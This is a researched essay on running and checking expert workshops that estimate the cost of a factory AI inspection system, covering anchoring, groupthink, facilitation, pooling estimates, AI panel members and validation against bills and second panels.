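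The Canadian and Norwegian researchers recommend opposite remedies. Buehler and his co-authors advise averaging the first private estimates, but in Norway that would have given 1,088 hours, which was worse than the groups' 1,548. For a cost workshop, a reasonable compromise is to discuss the steps together, estimate their costs in private and pool the results. The software professionals' private estimates after the discussion averaged 1,424 hours, so most of the improvement remained.

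Even the best of these figures was far too low. If the factory's project overran by 41%, the average in the Norwegian survey, it would cost $705,000 instead of $500,000.

### When the whole panel has the same job

The Norwegian experiment also shows what a panel from one field would have missed. The table in Moløkken-Østvold's thesis lists every participant's occupation. Before the discussion, the five programmers' estimates averaged 665 hours, and all were below 1,000, while the five client managers' estimates averaged 1,487. A panel of programmers would have agreed that the job was fairly small, and adding more programmers would not have helped.

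Moløkken-Østvold suggests several reasons why programmers underestimate. They tend to build an estimate from activities and forget some. They may also look more competent when they give a low figure, and they seldom find out how accurate their estimates were.

Averaging removes only the part of the error that people don't share. If each expert's error has standard deviation s, and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the error of an average of n experts has standard deviation

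s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If experts' errors are independent, averaging five estimates reduces the typical error to 45% of one expert's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five estimates reduces it only to 77%, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 71%.

Experts who make the same mistake agree with each other, so the spread of their answers won't reveal it. Their written reasons are more useful, because if every expert lists the same steps and risks, the panel may know only one side of the job. Organisers can then add someone who sees it from another side, such as the buyer who paid for the last installation.

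The Norwegian groups, which mixed people from four jobs, are the best evidence here for this remedy. Moløkken-Østvold thinks groups whose members had similar backgrounds might have corrected their optimism less, but the experiment had no such groups. Parallel panels don't help unless their members differ. Two panels recruited from the same plant could both forget that its night shift works differently.

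### The first figure and the highest rank

People who have just heard a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, even if they know it is arbitrary. At a seminar for software professionals, researchers explained this effect, called anchoring, and warned the audience that the next question was meant to mislead them. They then asked some people whether they had written more than one line of code an hour on their last project, and others whether they had written fewer than 200. Despite the warning, the first group went on to estimate their actual productivity at 12.4 lines an hour on average, and the second at 35.2. The effect was even stronger among people who had heard no explanation or warning.

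Working as a group does little to prevent bias toward a number that every member has already heard. Glen Whyte and James Sebenius found in 1997 that groups were no better than individuals at resisting such anchors.

If the notes of a cost workshop record who spoke first on each input to the formula, the organisers can use them to check for anchoring. They can count how often the agreed value falls on the same side of the median private estimate as the first speaker's figure. If the first figure had no influence, this should happen about half the time, and the chance of it happening for ten or more of 12 inputs would be about 2%. People who know a step well also tend to speak first, and they may deserve to persuade the others, so the pattern is more suspicious for inputs on which the first speaker had no special knowledge.

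The usual remedy is for everyone to write down a figure before anyone speaks, then reveal the figures together, as in planning poker, so that the first figure each person considers is their own. The planning poker study supports the procedure as a whole, but it didn't test the simultaneous reveal separately from the discussion.

Even when everyone writes down an estimate before seeing the others, people can still defer to a senior colleague afterwards. In 1954, Paul Torrance gave short puzzles to American bomber crews. When the pilot had the right answer, the crew adopted it more than nine times in ten, compared with about six times in ten when the gunner had it. Crews would have had reason to consider rank if pilots were better at puzzles, but that can't explain why they rejected gunners' correct answers so often.

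A second private estimate can reveal this kind of deference, because people who only gave way are likely to return to their own view. In Norway, the participants' second private estimates were on average about three-quarters of the way from their first estimates to the group's figure. Moløkken-Østvold takes this closeness, along with the questionnaires, as a sign that arguments had persuaded them. Still, 12 of the 20 gave a second estimate below the figure their group had just agreed, and only four gave a higher one.

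Group C agreed on 1,550 hours, but its programmer privately estimated 220 both before and after the discussion. The group was right to overrule the dissenter this time. Without the second private estimate, though, the record would wrongly show four people agreeing on 1,550.

If the second estimates move back towards the first ones, the organisers should treat the agreed figure as a compromise and show the private ranges beside it. They can also collect figures anonymously. Chuniversiteit mentions pressure from senior people, which suggests that revealing cards face to face doesn't completely remove deference.

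### What only one person knows

Groups spend most of their time on facts that everyone already has. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that a fact known to all four comes up is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

A fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance of being mentioned. People also find a fact more convincing when somebody else confirms it, and nobody else in the group can confirm a fact that only one person knows.

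In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups can choose badly when each member has only part of the information. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president, with profiles written so that one candidate was clearly the best. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the best candidate's advantages among the members, so that each person saw only a few. Together, these groups had all the facts, but fewer than a quarter of them chose the best candidate. Most members preferred a weaker candidate at the start, and the discussion seldom changed their minds.

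Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, with more than 3,000 groups. Groups whose information was divided in this way were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had all of it. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the information that only one member had. It made no difference whether members met in person or communicated by computer, which is somewhat reassuring for panels that can only meet online.

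The experiments make the problem look worse than it usually is, because the researchers deliberately chose misleading shared facts, while the factory's shared facts may only be incomplete. But a cost workshop exists because each expert knows something the others don't, so losing that knowledge would defeat its purpose.

The organisers can use the written reasons from the private estimates to check whether the group overlooked facts that only one member knew. They list every fact that only one expert wrote down, such as vibration from a nearby press, and tick those that appear in the workshop notes. If the notes contain most of the shared facts but few of these, the group's agreement rests on what its members already had in common.

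In *Is a meeting worth the time*, Medvec, Berger and colleagues recommend collecting information privately from members during the meeting, to bring out what only one person knows. The factory's organisers could pause before each step and give everyone two minutes to write down a cost that nobody has mentioned. Another remedy is to make clear who knows what. Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum (1995) found that groups solving a fictional murder discussed more of the information that only one member held when everyone knew which member had extra clues about which suspect. The initials on the factory's process diagram likewise show the group who knows each step.

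### Agreement without accuracy, and groupthink

Groups can also converge without exchanging reasons. A team in Zurich asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and paid them for accurate answers. The students answered each question five times. Some saw the others' answers between rounds and some didn't. The answers of those who did grew more alike, but the average answer didn't become significantly more accurate. As the range of answers narrowed, the truth more often lay near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident.

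Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola replied in 2017 that the effect depends on who influences whom. In their online experiment with more than 1,300 people, everyone had equal influence in some networks, while in others one person was connected to everybody else. In the equal networks, the average became more accurate even as the answers converged. In the networks with a central person, the average tended to move towards that person's opinion, whether or not it was accurate.

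The explanation is that people who were nearly right tended to revise their answers less. For example, the installation estimates of 600, 800, 900 and 1,300 hours average 900. If all four experts move halfway towards the average, it remains 900. If the production engineer stays at 1,300 and the other three move halfway, it rises to 950. If instead only the supplier stays, at 600, it falls to about 863. The group's average therefore improves only if the people who know most also revise least. In a factory, the person who revises least could be a supplier who wants to make a sale.

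The warning sign is that the ranges narrowed without any new fact in the notes to justify it. The organisers can also check whether the person who moved least between the two private estimates gave evidence. If not, they can pool the first estimates instead of the second. The Zurich and American experiments both used factual questions and showed participants numbers without reasons, so people in an ordinary workshop discussion may do better than the groups in either experiment.

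Groupthink is a broader explanation for bad agreement. Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1972 after studying American foreign policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group value harmony so much that they suppress their doubts and stop looking for alternatives. Behavioural Insights Ltd, a consultancy that began inside the British government, lists three common biases in project delivery: groupthink, optimism bias, and the tendency to keep spending because of money already spent.

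Janis's full theory is famous, but the evidence for it is limited. He chose cases that he knew had ended badly, and groups that made good decisions may have been just as close-knit. In a 1977 laboratory test of part of the theory, Matie Flowers had some group leaders state their own view early and others hold back and encourage discussion. Groups with leaders who held back proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members already knew each other made no difference. In 1994, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined the results of a number of such tests and found that closeness harmed decisions mainly when it consisted of members liking one another and other conditions for groupthink were present. A shared commitment to the task tended to help.

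Organisers should worry more about whether someone powerful has already announced an answer than about whether the experts are friends. One warning sign in the records is a meeting where nobody objected even though the private estimates had been far apart. The Norwegian groups worked in the same company and knew one another's jobs, but on the videotapes everyone got a hearing and people discussed their differences openly. If the plant manager has a budget in mind, the simplest precaution is to keep that figure from the experts until they have written their second private estimates.

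## What the facilitator does, and how much it matters

Private estimates and hidden budgets protect a workshop only if someone enforces them while six people are talking. In the second workshop, the facilitator does this, and also has to get a range for each step from people who know different parts of it, without suggesting any figures.

### Thirty-five minutes on one step

The installation step might go like this, with three organisers in the room.

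| Minutes | Facilitator | Analyst | Note-taker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–3 | Points to the installation card on the diagram and reads out what the step covers | Shows the formula's term for the step, without numbers | Writes down the start time |
| 3–15 | Asks someone who initialled the card what happened on their last installation, then asks the others | Adds a term if somebody names a missing cost | Writes down each reason and who gave it |
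| 15–18 | Asks everyone who knows the step to write a range alone | Collects the forms | Notes who left the form blank |
| 18–28 | Asks what would have to happen for the lowest and highest figures to be right | Shows the ranges without names | Records any new fact |
| 28–31 | Asks for a second private range | Works out how much the remaining gap changes the total cost | Records changes to the formula |
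| 31–35 | Describes the disagreement that remains and checks the wording with the group | Enters every range | Writes down the agreed wording |

Five steps at this pace take just under three hours. The facilitator asks for reasons before figures because people who have heard a number tend to argue about it. Keeping the diagram on the wall lets the facilitator point to the installation card when the discussion drifts back to training the model, which software people usually find more interesting.

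Most of this work is asking questions, which groups rarely do unprompted. *Engaged Decision Making*, Rouwette and Franco's handbook on supporting team decisions, cites the psychologist Robert Bales, who coded what people said in small groups. Only 7% of contributions were questions, while 56% were attempted answers. He explained that anyone who asks a question gives up their turn to speak. Participants can pick up the habit. In a project on the quality of life in a city district, an official kept proposing solutions while the others were still discussing the problem. Halfway through the second meeting, she stopped herself from proposing another and said she thought she needed to ask a question.

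The facilitator can describe a minority position without naming the person who holds it, for example by saying, "One account is that the press will shake the cameras, and another is that new mountings prevent this." Leaving names out also makes past failures easier to discuss. If the maintenance technician fitted the mountings that shook loose last time, asking what happened will get a fuller answer than asking who did it.

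Agreeing on a stopping rule before the meeting helps, because a facilitator who decides when to stop can influence the result without saying anything about costs. Suppose each round of discussion is equally likely to leave the group's figure above or below 900 hours, regardless of earlier rounds. A facilitator who always stops after one round will end below 900 half the time. One who allows up to three rounds, but stops as soon as the figure falls below 900, will end below 900 seven times in eight. Real rounds influence each other, so the effect would usually be smaller. A reasonable rule is to stop when a round produces no new fact, or when the remaining gap changes the total by less than, say, $10,000.

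### The same step, steered and not steered

Both versions of this exchange are invented. In the steering version, the facilitator opens with "We have 900 hours for installation, which looks about right. Does anybody have a problem with that?" The supplier says 900 is generous. The production engineer says the press next to the line ruined the pictures on the last job. "That sounds like an unusual case," the facilitator replies. "So we're all somewhere around 900?" Nobody answers, and the analyst types 900.

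In the neutral version, the facilitator points to the card and asks the production engineer, "What happened the last time somebody fitted cameras here?" The engineer describes the press and the ruined pictures. The supplier says that newer mountings prevent this. The facilitator asks, "How could we find out whether they would work on this line?" The technician offers to measure the frame's vibration on Monday. The facilitator repeats both accounts, asks whether they are correct, and has everyone write down a range. One figure is far above the rest, so the facilitator asks, "What would have to go wrong for that one to be right?"

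The steering facilitator distorts the estimate without stating a false fact or arguing for a low cost. They mention a number first, treat silence as agreement, and decide that the engineer's evidence is unusual, though they have no basis for that judgement about installation.

Even in the neutral version, the facilitator chooses who speaks first. The supplier and the production engineer both initialled the card, and the facilitator let the person with the highest estimate begin. Someone who wanted a high figure could do the same. Tossing a coin for the first speaker at each step removes that choice.

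Rouwette and Franco describe three ways in which even a careful facilitator affects the content of a discussion. The first is the format. A cost workshop asks for hours and prices, so a worry that the night shift will switch the system off may never enter the model because nobody can express it as hours or prices. The second is directing attention, for instance to the largest term in the model. The third is repeating back what people have said. If someone says "the press ruined the pictures" and the facilitator replies "So you're saying it might take longer", the group will go on to discuss the facilitator's weaker version.

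Facilitators also bring memories of other projects. Rouwette and Franco mention two workshops on women's careers in universities in which "masculine norms" came up. In the first, the phrase covered full-time work and a culture of overwork, and they think the facilitator of the second probably remembered this. Someone who has just costed cameras for a bottling plant could similarly assume they know what "installation" means, so it is safer to ask the experts what they mean.

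### Why one person shouldn't do all three jobs

The facilitator watches the participants, the analyst keeps the formula working, and the note-taker records who said what. Rouwette and Franco describe facilitation as intensive and exhausting because it requires close attention to what people say and how they say it. A facilitator who is also fixing a spreadsheet can easily miss a technician shaking her head in disagreement.

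Combining the jobs also creates a conflict of interest. The analyst wants a formula that runs, and so has a reason to fit each objection into an existing term. If the analyst also chairs the discussion, a production engineer who thinks the formula is wrong has to persuade the person who wrote it. If the analyst also writes the notes, the only record of the argument comes from someone who took a side in it.

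Two extra organisers at both workshops would add about 13 hours of work, or $1,300 at the plant's rate, plus preparation. That is a small expense for a $500,000 decision. A firm that can spare only two people should have one of them only facilitate, and should check the other's notes against a recording.

Ackermann and colleagues had four facilitators at each workshop, so one could observe at any time. They took photographs and kept time-stamped notes, which they used afterwards to review the workshop. In a cost workshop, the same kind of record would show whether the first figure came from an expert or from the facilitator.

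Handwriting and the arrangement of notes can affect a workshop's result. In *Prioritisation by 'dot-voting' in roadmapping workshops*, McKenzie, Gill and Phaal (2019) observed three planning workshops where people voted by putting sticky dots on each other's notes. Participants often complained that they couldn't read the notes. Votes for popular notes built up quickly and then levelled off, which suggests people were looking at earlier votes before placing theirs. Grouping the notes into clusters had a moderate influence on the voting, and facilitators differed in how much grouping they did. Three workshops are too few to measure these effects, but avoiding them takes little effort. If the experts vote on which cost terms deserve the most time, they can do it on paper.

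### Whose model is it?

An analyst's formula can become the group's model simply because the experts don't object to it. There are signs that this happens in group model building. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 81 projects in *Group Model Building*, a 1999 conference paper, and about a quarter of them started from a model prepared beforehand. Of the 52 projects that built a quantitative model with people other than students, only 31 reports mentioned that the client helped write the equations or supply the numbers. In nine of those, the consultants wrote the equations and then showed them to the participants, who could suggest changes.

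Consultants who know the mathematics will often write better equations, and a client can approve a good formula without having written it. But a production engineer who sees 12 finished equations on a screen is unlikely to notice that one is missing.

Defenders of these workshops can reply that a written script and a log of changes expose this kind of influence. Ackermann and colleagues' experience partly supports this. They worked as two pairs, and when they wrote down their methods, each pair found that steps it thought obvious were unclear to the other. They had to keep asking "how do you do that?" until the missing steps were written down. A script that only its author has read may leave out many choices. Organisers can test a script by asking an outsider to run a practice session from it.

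A log of changes to the formula might look like this.

| Time | Change | Who asked for it | Reason | Effect on the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:20 | Add lost production, set to zero for now | Production engineer | An overrun would stop the line | None yet |
| 10:45 | Remove the arrow from testing back to image collection | Analyst | Keeps the formula short | −$40,000 |
| 11:10 | Combine equipment and computing into one item | Analyst | Saves time | None |

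The analyst asked for two of the three changes, and the only one that affected the total lowered it. The organisers can read such log entries aloud before the meeting ends and ask the experts whether they agree. The log can't show questions the facilitator never asked or remarks that nobody followed up. A second panel might reveal those if it has a different facilitator, since the same one could miss the same things again.

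### What the reviews of group model building measured

Most of the evidence on facilitated modelling comes from group model building. The main review, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), identified 107 cases. More than 20 years later, Rouwette and Franco reported that 88 of these evaluations relied mainly on observation and the researchers' own reflections. An earlier review of 81 projects by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom gives a fuller breakdown.

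| How the researchers judged the results | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Observation, in a few cases with interviews | 67 |
| A questionnaire after the project | 12 |
| An objective measure before and after, without a control group | 1 |
| An objective measure before and after, with a control group but no random assignment | 1 |

This review tracked outcomes such as insight, commitment, communication and consensus, but not accuracy. Of the 71 projects that reported on insight, 67 reported an increase. Participants' reactions were reported as positive in all 21 projects that mentioned them, which is hard to believe. Rouwette and colleagues suspect that successful projects are more likely to be published, and cite a warning that clients and consultants may play down failures to save face.

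The two studies with objective measures found significant gains in insight but weaker results for agreement. In one, on health insurance, participants' views of the problem did not become significantly more alike. In the other, participants moved closer on the system's goals but not significantly on strategies for changing it. Since nearly all the other projects relied on impressions, their reports of consensus may be too optimistic.

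About half of the projects on real problems led to changes in the organisation. That may be a good reason to hold a workshop if a firm mainly wants its staff to act on a plan, but this result is weak evidence about whether the staff estimated the plan's cost correctly.

Research has improved since then. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including controlled experiments. They found some evidence that group model building supports communication and consensus better than traditional facilitation, but little evidence to help organisers choose between its tools. They also recommended supplementing surveys with more objective measures.

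*Assessing the efficacy of a group model building workshop* (2020) used one such measure. The researchers interviewed participants before several community workshops, then compared each person's description of the problem with the models from the workshops. Rouwette and Franco count the study as further evidence that workshops bring people's views closer together. The same comparison is possible in a cost workshop, using the versions of the process that each expert drew alone, but it would still measure agreement rather than accuracy.

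### Experiments that change the procedure

McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, tested whether building a model helps people use information that only one of them holds. Participants played department managers at the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine, and had to choose policies to improve its performance. Each department had its own information, and a good solution required combining it. The experiment compared four conditions:

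- Participants read only the minutes of a meeting.
- Participants built a causal loop diagram themselves. This is a drawing of what affects what, including the effects that feed back on their own causes.
- Participants received a finished diagram.
- Participants received a finished diagram and all the information.

Using a model did not change how much importance people attached to the critical information, how well they understood the structure of the problem, or how confident they were. This discouraging result comes from the most direct test available of one of the main reasons for holding paired workshops. It is better evidence than the 67 projects that researchers judged by observation, because those were case studies without a control group.

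The experiment's results may not fully apply to a factory workshop. Participants learned about the problem from a briefing, while the production engineer saw the press ruin the pictures and may argue the point more forcefully. The study also tested the diagram, not the facilitator's skill. Among participants who built a diagram themselves, those who understood the problem better and gave more weight to the critical information also tended to be more confident. If the same is true in workshops, confidence is a more useful signal from experts who helped to build a model than from those who were only shown one, though the correlation doesn't prove that building it was the cause.

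*Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) reports another experiment, with real board members and information again divided among them. A discussion procedure made them feel they had weighed the pros and cons better, but it did not improve their decisions. The majority's initial view strongly influenced the outcome. The board members were satisfied anyway, which is a good reason not to judge a facilitator by feedback forms.

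A narrower instruction seems to work better. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2014), in *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems*, found that groups made better decisions when they made an if–then plan to review their information. A factory version could be "If we are about to accept a figure, then we will read out every reason that only one person wrote down." This gives the group a definite moment to act, unlike general advice to weigh all the evidence. The group already has these reasons in writing from the private estimates.

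These experiments changed the procedure rather than the facilitator. In field projects, the two are hard to separate because the same people often design the method, run the meeting and evaluate it. Rouwette and Franco report a study of 26 decision conferences, which are meetings where a facilitator helps a group compare options using a model. Participants' openness to change predicted the reported benefits better than characteristics of the method or the setting did. Participants reported both their openness and the benefits in questionnaires, so cheerful people may have scored high on both. Still, the study is a reason for caution about crediting a good result to the facilitator when the group was already willing to cooperate.

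On this evidence, avoiding a bad facilitator matters more than finding a brilliant one. Experiments on anchoring, and the 1977 test in which some leaders stated their own view early, show that whoever runs a meeting can easily distort it. There is much less evidence that an exceptional facilitator makes an estimate more accurate, so a competent outsider with a tested script is probably enough.

### Running the workshop by video

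There is no good test of whether a facilitator does better online than in person. Lu, Yuan and McLeod found no difference between meeting in person and by computer for groups whose information was divided among their members, and the COVID-19 modellers liked the control that video calls gave their facilitator.

That control also makes it easier to steer the group. When the diagram is on a wall, the production engineer can walk over to the installation card while the supplier is talking about cameras, but on a shared screen everybody sees the part that the facilitator has chosen. Giving each expert a copy to open and move around separately solves most of this. The facilitator also sees less of the experts on a screen. Rouwette and Franco describe emotions building up in a group through facial expressions and small movements before anyone speaks, and these are easy to miss in six small windows.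 The organisers could let experts privately message the note-taker about doubts they don't want to say aloud.

### AI systems as facilitators and panel members

In *Automating AI Expert Consensus*, a paper for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Bell and Longshore (2025) consider how language models could carry out seven methods of reaching agreement, including Delphi and Cooke's test-weighted method. For a Delphi exercise, they propose at least three AI roles: an expert, a facilitator who guides the rounds, and a synthesiser who summarises the answers. They hope such panels could help when human experts are unavailable or too expensive. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment.

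Some of their design choices would cause problems in a cost workshop. They suggest a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, to keep the AI facilitator neutral and avoid accidental bias. This makes the model more consistent, but if it tends to treat rare problems as unimportant, it would do so every time. They also say that one AI can usually be both facilitator and synthesiser, so the same AI would again chair the discussion and write the record. Their list of safeguards includes audit logs, checkpoints and a final judgement by a human.

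Bell and Longshore list imitating human diversity as a challenge for AI panels, and suggest mixing models, personas and temperatures. Mixing models could help because different models may make different mistakes, but a higher temperature only spreads out the answers of the same model. Estimates from five simulated engineers will not account for a press beside this particular line unless somebody has told the models about it, and averaging the estimates would not reveal the omission.

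In a rehearsal, the manufacturer could ask a simulated installer or safety inspector to list what the diagram leaves out, then let the real experts accept or reject each item. The simulated expert's figures should stay out of the pool, because pooling would treat them as an independent opinion, which they are not.

An AI system is easier to trust as a second note-taker, because the organisers can check its work against a recording. After the first workshop, they could ask it to list every fact that only one person mentioned, then compare its list with the human note-taker's. If it leaves out the press, which one engineer mentioned once, it isn't ready to run the second workshop.

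## Testing and reporting the estimate

The manufacturer has to decide years before anyone can know the inspection system's actual cost. In the meantime, it can compare the model's $500,000 estimate with the cost of whole projects, try the formula on a finished project, check individual steps against bills and time logs, and ask a second panel.

Many estimators skip such tests. The audit agency GAO scores federal cost estimates on four traits and calls an estimate reliable only if it does well on all of them. *Behind the Scenes* (Leotta, 2025) reports that GAO fully assessed 88 estimates between 2014 and 2023 and found only six reliable. The weakest trait was credibility, which covers sensitivity analysis, risk analysis, cross-checks and comparison with an independent estimate. *GAO Cost Guide and 10 Years of Cost Estimate Assessments* (Wilder and Leotta, 2024) reports that credibility averaged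 2.3 out of 5, while the other three traits averaged 3.0 to 3.5. GAO often audits programmes that are already in trouble, so these figures probably make federal estimating look worse than it is.

One of the failures relied heavily on expert judgement. The Small Business Administration estimated that a new computer system would cost about $19 million, but did no sensitivity analysis, risk analysis or cross-checks. GAO gave the estimate the lowest possible rating for credibility.

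### Comparing the total with whole projects

Without discounting, as the factory's definition requires, the total five-year cost is about $2.98 million for the IBM forecasting project and about $779,000 for its bare-bones alternative. The workshops' $500,000 is below both, even though the bare-bones figure assumes a nearly finished model and free data and computing.

The gap comes from upkeep, which costs $30,000 a year for the factory and $122,840 for the bare-bones version. The factory costs more than twice as much to build, at $350,000 with equipment and computing compared with $165,000. The bare-bones version has two engineers spending 30% of their time on maintenance, or about 900 hours a year between them, while the factory's experts allowed 300. If the factory also needed 900 hours, its total would rise to $800,000. The experts may have good reasons for the lower figure, but somebody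 should ask them what those are.

Cost totals from different projects rarely cover the same items. Burnard, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the CCS Cost Network 2025 Workshop*, summarise a meeting of about 50 carbon-capture specialists and advise against comparing project costs directly. The project estimates treated taxes, insurance, inflation and owners' costs differently, and site conditions such as local wages also changed the totals. The organisers should therefore adjust an outside figure to their own written definition before interpreting any difference from their estimate.

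The manufacturer can also look at how far its own projects overran. Suppose eight earlier automation projects cost 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4 times their approved estimates. Two stayed within their estimates, half cost more than 1.3 times the estimate, and a quarter cost at least 1.9 times. For the inspection system, 1.3 times the estimate is $650,000 and 1.9 times is $950,000.

Such a record can overstate or understate the risk. If the earlier estimators counted each step once, part of their overruns was rework, which the factory's formula already includes. If they made their estimates after the detailed design, the record understates the risk for a system that exists only as a diagram. The cost of a dry dock at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard grew fourfold in two and a half years. Wilder and Leotta report that the Navy analysed the risks when the design was 15% complete and did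 not update the analysis for the final design. They also report that the Navy had no documented cross-checks or independent estimate.

### Running the formula on a finished project

If the supplier has a customer whose inspection line is already running and who will share the bills, the organisers can test the formula on that project. The experts fill in the formula using only what people knew when the project started, while one organiser keeps the final cost hidden from them. That organiser then compares their estimate with the bills, step by step.

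| | Formula | Bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect and label images | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Train and test | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Install and connect | $80,000 | $190,000 |
| Everything else | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Total | $390,000 | $420,000 |

The estimated total is only 7% too low, but the formula gives less than half the real cost of installation. An overestimate of the training cost offsets most of that error. On a line with shinier parts, where training really is expensive, the errors would not cancel.

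One finished project is little evidence of whether the experts' ranges are wide enough. Even with three projects, ranges that contain the true cost only half the time have a one-in-eight chance of containing it in all three. A customer who agrees to share the bills is also likely to be satisfied, so the project may have gone better than most.

### Checking single steps against bills and time logs

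The factory can test some steps within a week. Suppose the 600 hours for collecting and labelling images include 400 for labelling, at three minutes for each of 8,000 images. In a timed test, two inspectors label 100 images and average four and a half minutes per image. At that rate, labelling would take 600 hours instead of 400, and with the expected repeats the total cost would rise by about $27,000.

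Prices need checking as well as hours. Neves, Gama and Garcia (2026) describe a case in *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* in which such checks halved the result. Six students in Brazil used AI tools to build an assistant that helps programmers navigate unfamiliar code. The researchers compared the project's cost with the estimated cost of professionals building it without AI.

| | First analysis | After the checks |
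| --- | --- | --- |
| Source for the cost of AI tools | Amount of text processed × published prices | Billing records |
| Source for professionals' wages | National surveys, skewed towards big cities | Rates in the team's own region |
| Estimated cost without AI | $5,678 | $3,005 |
| Cost with AI | about $293, implied by the ratio | $304 |
| Ratio | 19.4 | 9.9 |

Nearly all of the drop came from the wages, since dividing the old $5,678 by the corrected $304 would still have given 18.7. Because of the billing error, the first analysis assigned 68% of the AI spending to one early phase, and the researchers concluded that the choice of model drove the cost. The coding tool actually had a flat monthly fee, so the amount of text it processed did not affect the bill.

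The ratio of 19.4 compares costs rather than hours of human work. The team logged 35.2 hours and estimated that professionals would have needed 329, or 9.3 times as many. Comparing the two ratios could have exposed the wage error, because together they imply that a professional's hour costs more than twice as much as a team member's.

The checks covered only part of the calculation. The students estimated the 329 hours themselves, afterwards, for work that nobody did, and Neves and colleagues accept that even the ratio of 9.9 may not be final. The tool costs also seem to include only one $19-a-month subscription for a team of six. If each student had needed one, the ratio would be about 5.

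The factory's formula multiplies the $100 hourly cost by 4,300 hours. This hourly cost has the same role as the wages did in Brazil, and the payroll office could check it in an afternoon.

### Two panels, one question

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), shows how far apart two panels can end up. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. They described the model by the hardest hacking exercise it could solve, and asked the question for five exercises of increasing difficulty. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI.

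The researchers split the experts into two groups, each with people from the public and private sectors, and put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Both groups had the same material and 15 minutes per exercise. Each expert read the description, wrote a private estimate, discussed it with the group for five minutes, and then revised it. The reported figures are the averages of the revised estimates.

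| Fastest human team's time on the exercise | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

On the hardest exercise, the three people in Group A gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both gave 38%. Relative to the 25% baseline, Group A expected the AI to help more than three times as much as Group B did. If only one group had taken part, the experts would have seemed to agree closely.

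Group A argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises isolate single problems, while real malware work involves many connected ones. It also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. The researchers' summary gives a chance of 40% to 65% for models that master the whole set of exercises, but none of the five final estimates for the hardest exercise is in that range.

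The study can't fully separate the effect of who was in each group from the effect of the discussions. The groups nearly agreed after the first exercise, but their private estimates for the second, made after one discussion, were 35% to 55% in Group A and 25% to 30% in Group B. Before the last discussion, a member of Group B wrote that discussion had shifted their attention from how hard an exercise was to whether it resembled a real network. If the discussions had no effect, a random split would still have put the two lowest estimators together in the group of two one time in ten. Collecting private estimates for all five exercises before anyone spoke would have given a clearer answer.

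The sample is small. Nine experts took part, two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded the answers of two others who misread the question. But a cost workshop is about the same size, and most firms would run only one.

If a second panel prices the inspection system at $724,000, the organisers can trace the difference between the two panels' estimates to particular terms, because each panel built a formula.

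| Term | First panel | Second panel | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed tests | Repeat the training | Collect new images, then repeat the training | $80,000 |
| Lost production | None | 20 hours at $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Installation hours per pass | 900 | 1,300 | about $44,000 |

The production schedule can settle the question of lost production. Each panel now has its own complete answer, so the two can discuss the other terms together.

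If the organisers have to report one total before the panels settle these points, the gap between the panels' totals also gives a rough measure of how much the estimate depends on who took part. With two panels, the standard error of their average is half the gap, here $112,000 around an average of $612,000. A small gap can occur by chance even when panels' totals vary widely. If their standard deviation is $158,000, as this gap implies, two panels will come within $50,000 of each other about one time in six.

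The second panel should come from outside the plant if possible. GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* recommends an independent estimate by a group outside the organisation buying the system.

### "Largely ad hoc", and what followed

Most of these tests need records that cost analysts have often failed to keep. For a 2007 RAND review, Lionel Galway interviewed senior analysts at the Air Force, NASA and private firms, and he described the elicitation methods of US defence and space cost analysts as "largely ad hoc". Analysts often questioned engineers from the project because nobody else was available, and they rushed the work or did it by post or web form. They kept so few records that it was almost impossible to check whether an expert's range had contained the final cost. Private firms seemed somewhat more careful, but they kept their methods secret. Galway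 acknowledged that the range of people he interviewed limited his findings.

He recommended a database that would pair each elicited range with the cost that followed. No such public database seems to exist, although defence analysts now have more written guidance. GAO published a cost guide in 2009 and revised it in 2020. Under a 2014 handbook for several agencies, analysts should treat an expert's range as covering only 70% of the possible outcomes. In *Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating*, Brown (2019) traces that rule to a 1970s survey that asked 1,000 petroleum engineers general-knowledge questions, such as the area of Canada. He found that the Defense Department still had no standard way of questioning experts, and proposed a five-step method.

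Miller (2020), in *An Investigation into Subject Matter Expert Elicitation in Cost Risk Analysis*, found that the handbooks gave no way to decide who counts as an expert and no process for updating an expert's estimate. He also compared Air Force estimates from one year to the next. The cost per unit changed, up or down, by an average of 12.0% in development estimates that used no expert judgement and 29.1% in those that relied on it most.

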